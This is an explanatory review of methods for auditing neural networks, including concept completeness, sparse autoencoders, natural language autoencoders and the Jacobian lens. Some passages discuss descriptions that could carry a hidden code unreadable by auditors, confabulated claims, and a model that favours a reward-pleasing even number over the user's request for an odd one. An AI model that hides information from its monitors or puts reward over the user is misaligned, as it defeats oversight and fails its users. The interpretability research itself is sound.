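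A network trained on everyday photographs, and never on X-rays, did as well as the disease detector. Race may be visible in very simple properties of the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work that identified race from the distribution of grey levels alone, with no information about where anything was in the image.

Unequal error rates don't prove that a network uses race either. In one of Glocker's two datasets, the disease-detection network wrongly reported "no finding" for Black patients about 3 percentage points more often than the 20% target. The gap disappeared when the researchers resampled the test patients so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease. But the network remained worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients.

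Glocker and colleagues looked for race inside the network by plotting the directions along which its activations varied most. Disease showed up clearly, but race and sex did not. Lampinen's results weaken this as evidence that the network ignored race, because a network can use a feature that barely shows in such plots. Glocker and colleagues also examined the network's outputs and found small differences between racial groups. They concluded that there was no strong evidence that the network used race, but they could not rule out a weak effect.

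Later networks may differ. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a large general-purpose X-ray model that both encoded race and missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients. Finding both in the same model doesn't show that one causes the other.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, came closer to testing this. They took activations from existing image models, erased everything from which a linear classifier could predict sex, race or age, and repeated their audit. Age groups then differed less in how often the system called ill patients healthy, so something in the erased information had contributed to those differences. It need not have been age itself, because the erasure also removes part of any sign of disease that becomes more common with age.

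### Whether anything is missing from the list

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, score a whole list of concepts by how well it can stand in for the layer it came from. They replace the layer's activations with each input's scores on the concepts, train a small network to turn those scores back into activations, and pass the result through the rest of the original network. Then

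completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance).

If a melanoma network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 80% of the time, completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75.

Leaving out a single concept can lower the completeness score from 1 to 0. Suppose that rulers and ink each appear in half the photographs, independently, and a network raises an alarm when exactly one of them is present. An auditor who knows only about rulers can predict the alarm no better than chance, so completeness is 0. Adding ink raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit with Shapley values, which average what a concept adds over every order in which the concepts could be added, so rulers and ink get 0.5 each. ICON would give both concepts 0 at this network's output, because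 neither correlates with the alarm by itself. The unexplained share would be 100% unless the outcome on the list happened to correlate with the alarm.

For a network that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Two were kinds of criticism, one seemed to concern the plot, and one was praise such as "excellent" and "wonderful". The researchers added phrases typical of each concept to the ends of reviews. The average score, originally 0.52, fell to 0.10 with the harshest phrases and rose to 0.68 with praise, so the network responds to these concepts.

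A high completeness score can still mislead an auditor. A list whose only entry is "the network's output" would be complete but explain nothing. Yeh's formula also compares predictions made from the list with the correct labels, not with the network's output. If rulers cause some of the melanoma network's mistakes, a list without rulers may avoid those mistakes and be more accurate than the network. Omitting the shortcut the network uses would then raise the list's completeness above 1.

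Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid this by comparing with the network's own outputs. They also show when a small unexplained part of a layer is safe to ignore. Rebuild the activations from the concepts, and let *R* be the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. Let *L* be the most that the output can change when the activations move by one unit. Then

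completeness error ≤ error after rebuilding the activations ≤ *L* × *R*,

where the completeness error is the smallest typical error that anyone could achieve in predicting the network's output from the concepts. If *R* is 2 and *L* is 0.5, the concepts can miss the output by at most 1 point in a typical case. If *L* is 10, they might miss it by 20. The guarantee also covers only the average over the inputs used to measure *R*, so a rare artefact could slip through.

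The inequality doesn't hold in reverse, since the output may not depend on most of what the concepts fail to rebuild. ICON's concepts left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained at every hidden layer of the skin-cancer networks, but an auditor can tell little from that figure alone about whether the list missed a shortcut. An unexplained share at the output is more informative. For the brain-age network, 22% of the output variance is unexplained, so a linear prediction from the whole list, age included, typically misses the network's estimate by nearly half a standard deviation. An auditor could start looking for the missing concept among the scans where that prediction is furthest off.

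## Discovering concepts with learned dictionaries

ICON can show an auditor that the list of concepts is missing something, but not what is missing. A sparse dictionary can suggest candidates because training finds its directions from the activations alone, and people interpret each direction afterwards. Most researchers train the dictionary as part of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct the activations of the network being audited.

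### How a layer could hold more concepts than numbers

The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

**h** = *a*₁**f**₁ + *a*₂**f**₂ + … + *a*ₘ**f**ₘ.

Here **h** is the activation, each **f** is the direction for one concept, and each *a* is the amount of that concept in the input. There are far more concepts than numbers in **h**, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. But for any one input, nearly all the amounts are zero.

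Suppose a layer has only two numbers and stores three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart: "ruler" at (1, 0), "ink" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "hair" at (−0.5, −0.87). A photograph with only a ruler has the activation (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so if we treat negative values as zero, only "ruler" remains. A photograph with a ruler and ink has the activation (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right two concepts remain, but at half their true strength. A photograph with all three has the activation (0, 0), the same as a photograph with none. The scheme therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

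### Training a sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder has to learn both the directions and the amounts from the activations alone. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

**s** = ReLU(*W***h** + **b**), **ĥ** = *V***s** + **c**.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of *V* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, **b** and **c** to minimise the average of

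‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + *λ* × (sum of the strengths).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

For the photograph with a ruler and ink, strengths of 1 and 1 would rebuild the activation exactly. But the loss is lowest when both strengths are 1 − *λ*, so the penalty makes the features too weak as well as reducing how many are active. Several newer designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders, for example, have no penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features for each input. In any of these designs, the dictionary typically has 16 to 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers.

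### Labelling the features

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered, unnamed directions. To label a feature, people or another language model look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such passages per feature and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it which ones did. The share of correct answers is the feature's interpretability score.

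A label can be wrong even when the feature is useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out Italian items almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

### How dictionary size decides which concepts appear

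The auditor chooses the number of features before training, and that number affects which features the dictionary finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2. The dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 features, of which about 35 to 44 were active per token. They then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that lowered the reconstruction error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised the error duplicated information it already had.

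Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768 features. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was also noticeably higher on text containing the phrase. An auditor who had trained only the smaller dictionary would have had no "make sure" concept to examine.

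Many of the other features in larger dictionaries are narrower versions of features in smaller ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

A single feature can also combine several concepts. The sparsity penalty favours one feature for "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square" because fewer features are then active, just as counting active entries favoured a separate entry for photographs with both a ruler and ink. To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The second dictionary broke down the feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, German, space, electricity and words starting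 with a capital E.

Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second dictionary explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Much of what distinguishes "Einstein" from a famous German scientist in general may be in the other 45%.

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features can't be divided further. Their results suggest that no dictionary size produces such a set, at least in the two small language models they studied. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. An auditor's count of the concepts in a layer therefore depends on the dictionary size the auditor chose, much as the number of groups on a line depended on *β*.

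### The "starts with S" feature that ignores "short"

Splitting is usually a minor problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". An auditor who finds both can use them together. The paper is mainly about a failure that is harder to notice.

One study examined how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words and had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on all of them and no others. However, it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe correctly detected the S.

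A second feature, active on variants of "short", carried the first-letter information instead. Its direction had a component along the probe's "starts with S" direction about a fifth the size of the main feature's, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Setting this feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. After the researchers removed the component along the probe's direction, setting the feature to zero had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, which the dictionary represented as part of the "short" feature.

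Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. It happens because the loss function penalizes the total strength of the active features. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles and are both present with strength 1. Two separate features have a total strength of 2 and a penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41*λ*. The autoencoder lowers its penalty by 0.59*λ* by leaving the "starts with S" feature inactive whenever the word is "short". In the paper's toy data, a dictionary recovered four concepts perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another.

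Choosing a dictionary by the number of bits it needs doesn't automatically prevent absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed this method in 2024 under the name MDL-SAEs. In the toy data, the broad concept was present in 25% of inputs and the narrow one in 5%. If a separate code records whether each feature is active, the two features take 0.81 + 0.29 = 1.10 bits per input without absorption. With absorption, the broad feature is active in only 20% of inputs, and the total falls to 0.72 + 0.29 = 1.01 bits.

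Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested arranging features in trees, so that a narrow feature can be active only when its parent is. The code then includes "short" only for words that start with S, which takes 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.99 bits. This removes the honest features' disadvantage but doesn't give them a clear advantage, because the absorbed features are never active together, and a code that used this fact would also take 0.99 bits.

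Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so an auditor who trains a larger dictionary to find missing concepts may also get features that miss more examples of the concepts already found. The true rates are probably higher than reported, because the researchers counted only cases where the main feature was completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominated.

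Absorption is hard to notice from the usual labels. A ruler feature might be active for five of the six scale bars in the melanoma study, while a feature for one manufacturer's bar has absorbed the sixth. The inputs that activate the ruler feature would all show rulers, so its label would look correct. The auditor could find the gap only by using photographs known to show the sixth bar, and so would still need labelled examples.

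### Concepts that form circles and curves

So far we have represented each concept with a single direction, but some concepts may need more. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with neighbouring days about 51 degrees apart. Tuesday and Thursday are therefore equally far along the direction that points to Wednesday, so we can't distinguish them using that direction alone.

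In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study how a dictionary represents such shapes. A manifold here is a curved structure with few dimensions, such as a circle or a bent sheet, though the researchers leave open whether the shapes in real networks meet the strict mathematical definition. A dictionary can represent a circle in two ways. It can use a small fixed group of features that together cover the plane containing the circle, which the researchers call capture. This takes at least three features because a feature's strength can't be negative. Or it can give each part of the circle its own feature, for example one per day, which they call tiling.

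With tiling, the dictionary has a feature for each day of the week but none for the week as a whole, so an auditor would see seven separate concepts and no sign that Sunday is next to Monday. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Some features respond to narrow parts of the shape, while others overlap and repeat each other. The auditor can then search for features that are active together more or less often than chance would predict. This method recovered the original groups in artificial data, but the researchers consider it unreliable when individual features respond to several things.

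They also checked whether the shapes affect what a model does. As they gradually moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the centre of one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly and predictably. A network's output generally changes continuously with its activations, so smoothness alone is weak evidence, and the predictability is more persuasive.

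The shapes may also explain why dictionary features vary between training runs. Two runs can divide the same circle at different points, and their features will then look different though neither run is wrong. The shapes don't explain absorption, which occurred in Chanin's toy data with ordinary single directions.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026) groups the directions into blocks in advance. Many of its researchers also worked on the manifold study. Each block has *b* directions, and the whole block is either active or inactive. The strengths inside an active block can take any value, including negative ones, so one block of two directions can represent an entire circle.

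Blocks make it cheaper to say what is active. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 blocks of four directions and eight blocks are active. Identifying them takes

log₂ C(1000, 8) ≈ 64 bits,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. An ordinary dictionary with the same 4,000 directions and 32 active ones takes

log₂ C(4000, 32) ≈ 265 bits.

Both also require 32 strengths at 7 bits each, which adds 224 bits and brings the totals to 288 for the blocks and 489 for the ordinary dictionary. But an ordinary dictionary allows any combination of directions, so it may need fewer than 32 to reach the same error. With about 18 active directions, its total would match that of the blocks.

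Fel and colleagues therefore compared complete descriptions, including the bits for the remaining error and a share of the bits for the dictionary itself, which the earlier calculation for GPT-2 had left out. They used DINOv3, a vision model, and allowed an error of 20% of the variation because this hardly hurt classification. The block dictionaries needed fewer bits than dictionaries of single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity they tried. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions still used only about three on average.

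These numbers come from one vision model, and results for language models may differ. In a test on artificial shapes, the block dictionaries recovered 93–97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary dictionary. However, the researchers made the data by adding shapes together, which is the structure a block dictionary assumes.

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, offers a more independent test. Earlier researchers had found neurons in it that each respond to curves at certain angles, and ordinary dictionary features each cover an even narrower range. One block covered all the angles. Three patterns that repeat as the angle changes accounted for most of the block's variation. One of them is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which fits an earlier observation that some curve neurons don't distinguish the two. An auditor with only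 the neurons or the ordinary features would have listed many curve detectors, although one concept, the angle of a curve, gives a shorter description.

A block still needs interpreting. The directions inside it have no fixed meaning because, as with the odd-one-out map, they can be rotated without changing what the block rebuilds. Fel and colleagues instead label the directions along which the block's contributions vary most.

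### Comparisons with simpler methods

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether dictionaries help detect concepts the auditor already has in mind. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained probes on either the activations of Gemma-2-9B or up to 128 dictionary features. The dictionary probes beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2% of the tasks. On average, they did not help when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the wording or language changed.

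The researchers also found that an unequal comparison can easily make dictionaries look better than they are. When the dictionary probes could use every token in the text and the ordinary probes only the last, the dictionary probes won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too. These results are good reason to prefer an ordinary probe when the concept is known. They are weaker evidence about whether the features are real, since even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probes only slightly.

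Korznikov and colleagues studied that question using artificial activations whose true concepts they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and contained about 20 of 3,200 concepts. In the more realistic version, where some concepts were far more common than others, all four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the concepts. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common ones. Explaining most of the variation is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right concepts, especially when an auditor is looking for a rare one.

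This test may be harsher than real use in one respect, because it has one active concept for every five numbers in the activation, while a typical dictionary in the same paper has one active feature for every 14. But the task was clearly possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the concepts when all were equally common. Another design recovered only three out of 3,200 under the same condition. The failing designs explained about 67% of the variation, and a reader could not tell from that figure how badly they had done.

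The researchers then ran a kind of null test on real language models. They kept part of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the others, either the directions or the encoder's weights stayed fixed.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
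|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first two rows are for different autoencoder designs. The version near random also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

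Dictionaries kept "near random" can learn more than the name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any target at right angles to that point. That is well above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in a layer with 2,304 numbers, and above the 0.4 that Leask and colleagues treated as a match between dictionaries for the same model. The completely fixed versions are the stricter test, and they did clearly worse on the measures in the table. Still, an auditor should not take a high interpretability score as proof. Auditors should compare it with the scores of these partly random dictionaries, just as they should compare a probe's accuracy with that of a probe on a random network.

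An auditor can test whether the concepts come from the network's training by applying the same method to a network with random weights, whereas a random dictionary tests the autoencoder. Heap and others reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can also interpret transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with random weights. As with the film-review probes, the information may come from the words themselves, so a sensible label is not evidence that the network learned the concept.

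### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Defenders of dictionaries reply that most of these tests check for known concepts, while dictionaries are meant to discover unknown ones. A position paper cited in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends in its title that sparse autoencoders be used to discover unknowns.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from Kantamneni's otherwise negative study. One task used a well-known collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A single dictionary feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar was also active on many sentences labelled grammatical, and most of those turned out to be ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In another task, distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a useful feature responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often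 ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

The researchers later showed that ordinary probes could have revealed both problems. For the second, they ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. That weakens the case for dictionaries, but they noticed both problems through dictionary features first. The grammar feature also did better than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the bad labels had only helped select the feature and had not shaped its direction.

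Other findings are harder to judge. Bhalla and colleagues mention that researchers have used dictionaries to debug deployed networks and to identify possible biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data, which describes chemical changes that affect how genes work. These biomarkers are still hypotheses. Fel and colleagues found a block in DINOv3 that seemed to respond to light. They rendered twelve three-dimensional models with the sun in different positions, and the block's strength followed the actual brightness. This is a good test of the label because the researchers controlled the light, but it doesn't show whether DINOv3 uses the block for anything.

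None of these studies compared a team using a dictionary with a team using simpler tools to find the same hidden concept, so the evidence supports using dictionaries to suggest concepts, but not the claim that they find more than other methods would. Following up a suggestion takes little work. For example, once a feature has suggested full stops as a concept, an auditor can label texts by their last character, train an ordinary probe, and test how deleting the full stop affects the model's answer.

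## Translating activations into plain language

After a dictionary is trained, people label its features by looking at the inputs that activate them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) skip this step by training a language model to describe activations in English. An auditor can read these descriptions immediately, but checking whether they are true is much harder.

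### How a natural language autoencoder works

Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text. The first half, the verbalizer, is a copy of the language model under audit. It receives a fixed prompt that requests a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token. The second half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers. If **h** is the activation, *z* the text and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation, training minimises

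*L* = average of ‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖².

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

1 − *L* / (average of ‖**h** − **m**‖²),

where **m** is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect rebuilding scores 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean, and the rebuilt versions have an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

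The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small reconstruction error. The loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable.

The verbalizer's text is readable mostly because of a warm start, a round of training before the main one. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, snippets of text and asked what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from Claude's answers. This brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. In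 early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the fraction of variance explained rose.

### What a text costs

A text can express an idea that no single dictionary entry covers, such as "the user may not be a native speaker". It can also carry much more information than a dictionary description. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a text of 500 tokens, roughly the limit here, could carry about 8,300 bits. The GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 entries needed about 1,405 bits per activation. Ordinary English carries far less than the maximum because many words are predictable, so a text has room for a code that the reconstructor can read but people can't.

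Turning a text back into an activation also requires a large part of a language model, whereas a dictionary only adds up directions. An auditor can see how much each dictionary feature contributes to the rebuilt activation, but can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular phrase in the text. Writing hundreds of tokens for every activation also takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

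### Checking the texts against the input

The researchers tested for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes should have disrupted any code that relied on wording or order. The fraction of variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Summarising each description in two or three sentences caused a much larger drop, but summarising also removes information stated openly in the description.

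The researchers then ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check each claim in its descriptions against the text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about names or details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The researchers call such inventions confabulation.

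They found two signs that a claim is true. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. But these descriptions are not independent evidence, because the same verbalizer wrote them all from similar activations and could easily repeat a mistake.

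Training improved the reconstruction, but the share of false claims stayed roughly the same. The descriptions became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what the activation was likely to contain, though on one the score rose only from 83% to 86%.

### Starting from false descriptions

If an autoencoder learns its English from the warm start, it might learn its errors there too. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a project from the MATS research programme, tested this by changing Claude's answers and training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

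In one version, every answer ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The main training removed the sentence from all descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without giving any information about the activation. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its answers, and training removed nearly all of that too.

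False statements were different. The researchers asked Claude to write nonsense related to each snippet, then trained as usual.

| Warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest answers | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Claude's false answers | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

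The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one produced about eleven times as many true claims as the other. The fraction of variance explained therefore fails this null test, much as it did with the partly random dictionaries.

One possible explanation is that a few true words provide most of the information the reconstructor needs. Even when Claude wrote nonsense, it nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the part of Claude's answers about the last token reached 0.67. The other possibility is that the false statements act as a code. For example, Claude wrote that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. If Claude tends to invent similar origins for similar crafts, the reconstructor can learn what "Portuguese fishing villages" stands for. Such a code would survive paraphrase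 and translation into French, so the earlier checks would not detect it.

The 0.7% may understate how much truth these texts contain. In the one published example, the autoencoder with the false start correctly identified exercise as the subject and quoted the final word fragment. The Qwen autoencoders are also much worse than Anthropic's. The MATS researchers report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. That autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.61) than the Qwen ones, which is another reason not to judge truthfulness by the reconstruction score. Honest training reduced the share of true claims for Qwen, whereas Anthropic found no trend. The difference could come from model size, the amount of training data or how each team judged the claims.

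### Claims about the input and claims about thinking

An auditor can usually read the input, and uses the autoencoder to get claims about what the model is doing with it, such as "the model suspects that this is a test". There is no text to compare these claims with. A verbalizer that describes inputs accurately could still be wrong about what the model is doing with them.

Suppose a model reads a customer's complaint about a late refund, and the activation encodes only the topic. The verbalizer might correctly report that the text concerns a refund, but also report that the model is planning an apology, because apologies often follow complaints. Checking the first claim against the complaint doesn't test the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things that go beyond the activation. The warm start adds to this concern, because Claude had seen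 only the text when it wrote what a model must be thinking.

Researchers can get better evidence by changing the model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description of its activation with mouse words. They then rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. This could have happened even if the model had not planned "rabbit", since the added direction might promote "mouse" in any context.

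Another experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, although neither word names a number. The researchers warn that the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

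### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answer from the surrounding text. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Karvonen and others introduced the name and showed that first training the model to reconstruct the surrounding text improves its answers.

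An oracle is convenient when the auditor knows what to ask, but the question can bias its answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer that doesn't come from the activation. A natural language autoencoder isn't given a question, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence. It can also suggest a possibility nobody would have asked about, as it did when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages.

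When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. The oracles also confidently made up explanations. The researchers trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, so better ones may be possible.

They also tested whether a verbalizer makes a good starting point for training an oracle. It worked better than an ordinary copy of the model, but a verbalizer with only the warm start sometimes beat one with the full training. A simpler method, which first trains the model to repeat the 1 to 50 tokens before the activation, was often about as good and took less compute. So the main training may not add much to the verbalizer's general ability to read activations.

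### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a method for translating activations into single tokens without a second language model. The lens measures which tokens an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

They first calculate, for one layer,

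*J* = average of ∂(final-layer activation at token *t*′) / ∂(activation at token *t*),

over 1,000 texts and all positions *t*′ at or after *t*. *J* is a table of how fast each number in the final layer rises, on average, as each number in the chosen layer rises. The lens then computes

scores = *W* × norm(*J***h**),

where "norm" rescales the result and *W* is the model's own table for turning a final-layer activation into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the description. TCAV also uses gradients, but for one input at a time. Averaging over many texts removes effects that are peculiar to one context, and leaves what the activation generally disposes the model to say.

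So each token has its own direction in the layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so combinations of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations. They compare it to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience about which information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning.

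In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged. For example, if the directions for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0.5, 3, 2). The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with such a hidden step, swapping produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

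To test whether the J-space is special, researchers found directions for concepts by averaging activations instead of using the lens. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped concepts using only one part at a time.

| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's top five when naming a choice | New answer to a question with a hidden step |
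|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance of the directions in the first test and about 10–15% in the second. In the first test, the researchers scaled both parts to the same size, which made the J-space part nearly four times as strong relative to the remainder as it naturally is. That test therefore shows that the J-space directions are unusually potent, but does not measure how much they contribute at their normal strength. In the second test, the researchers ran a control in which they held the J-space amounts of the hidden concept fixed. The remainder's success fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

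As with a probe, seeing a token in the lens doesn't prove that the model is using it. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish despite the replacement.

### An outside test of the lens

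Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Their results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic invited the comments in this collection and shared an advance draft with the commenters.

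The tests on several languages and on misspelled words worked. Swapping concepts shifted the model's reports slightly in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks the cause may be mistakes in the replication or a weaker model.

For questions with a hidden step, exchanging the answers always worked better than exchanging the hidden concepts. This matters because the direction for "France" may already contain some of "Paris". Exchanging countries would then change the capital without any reasoning from one to the other. Gurnee and colleagues had found evidence against this explanation for Claude, where exchanging the hidden concept took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answer. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy to separate the two.

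He is still convinced that models store intermediate results in directions that many later computations can use, and that the lens finds some of them. He expects it to miss concepts and produce many false positives, so he would use it to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. Trying it takes little data, since ten texts work almost as well as 1,000.

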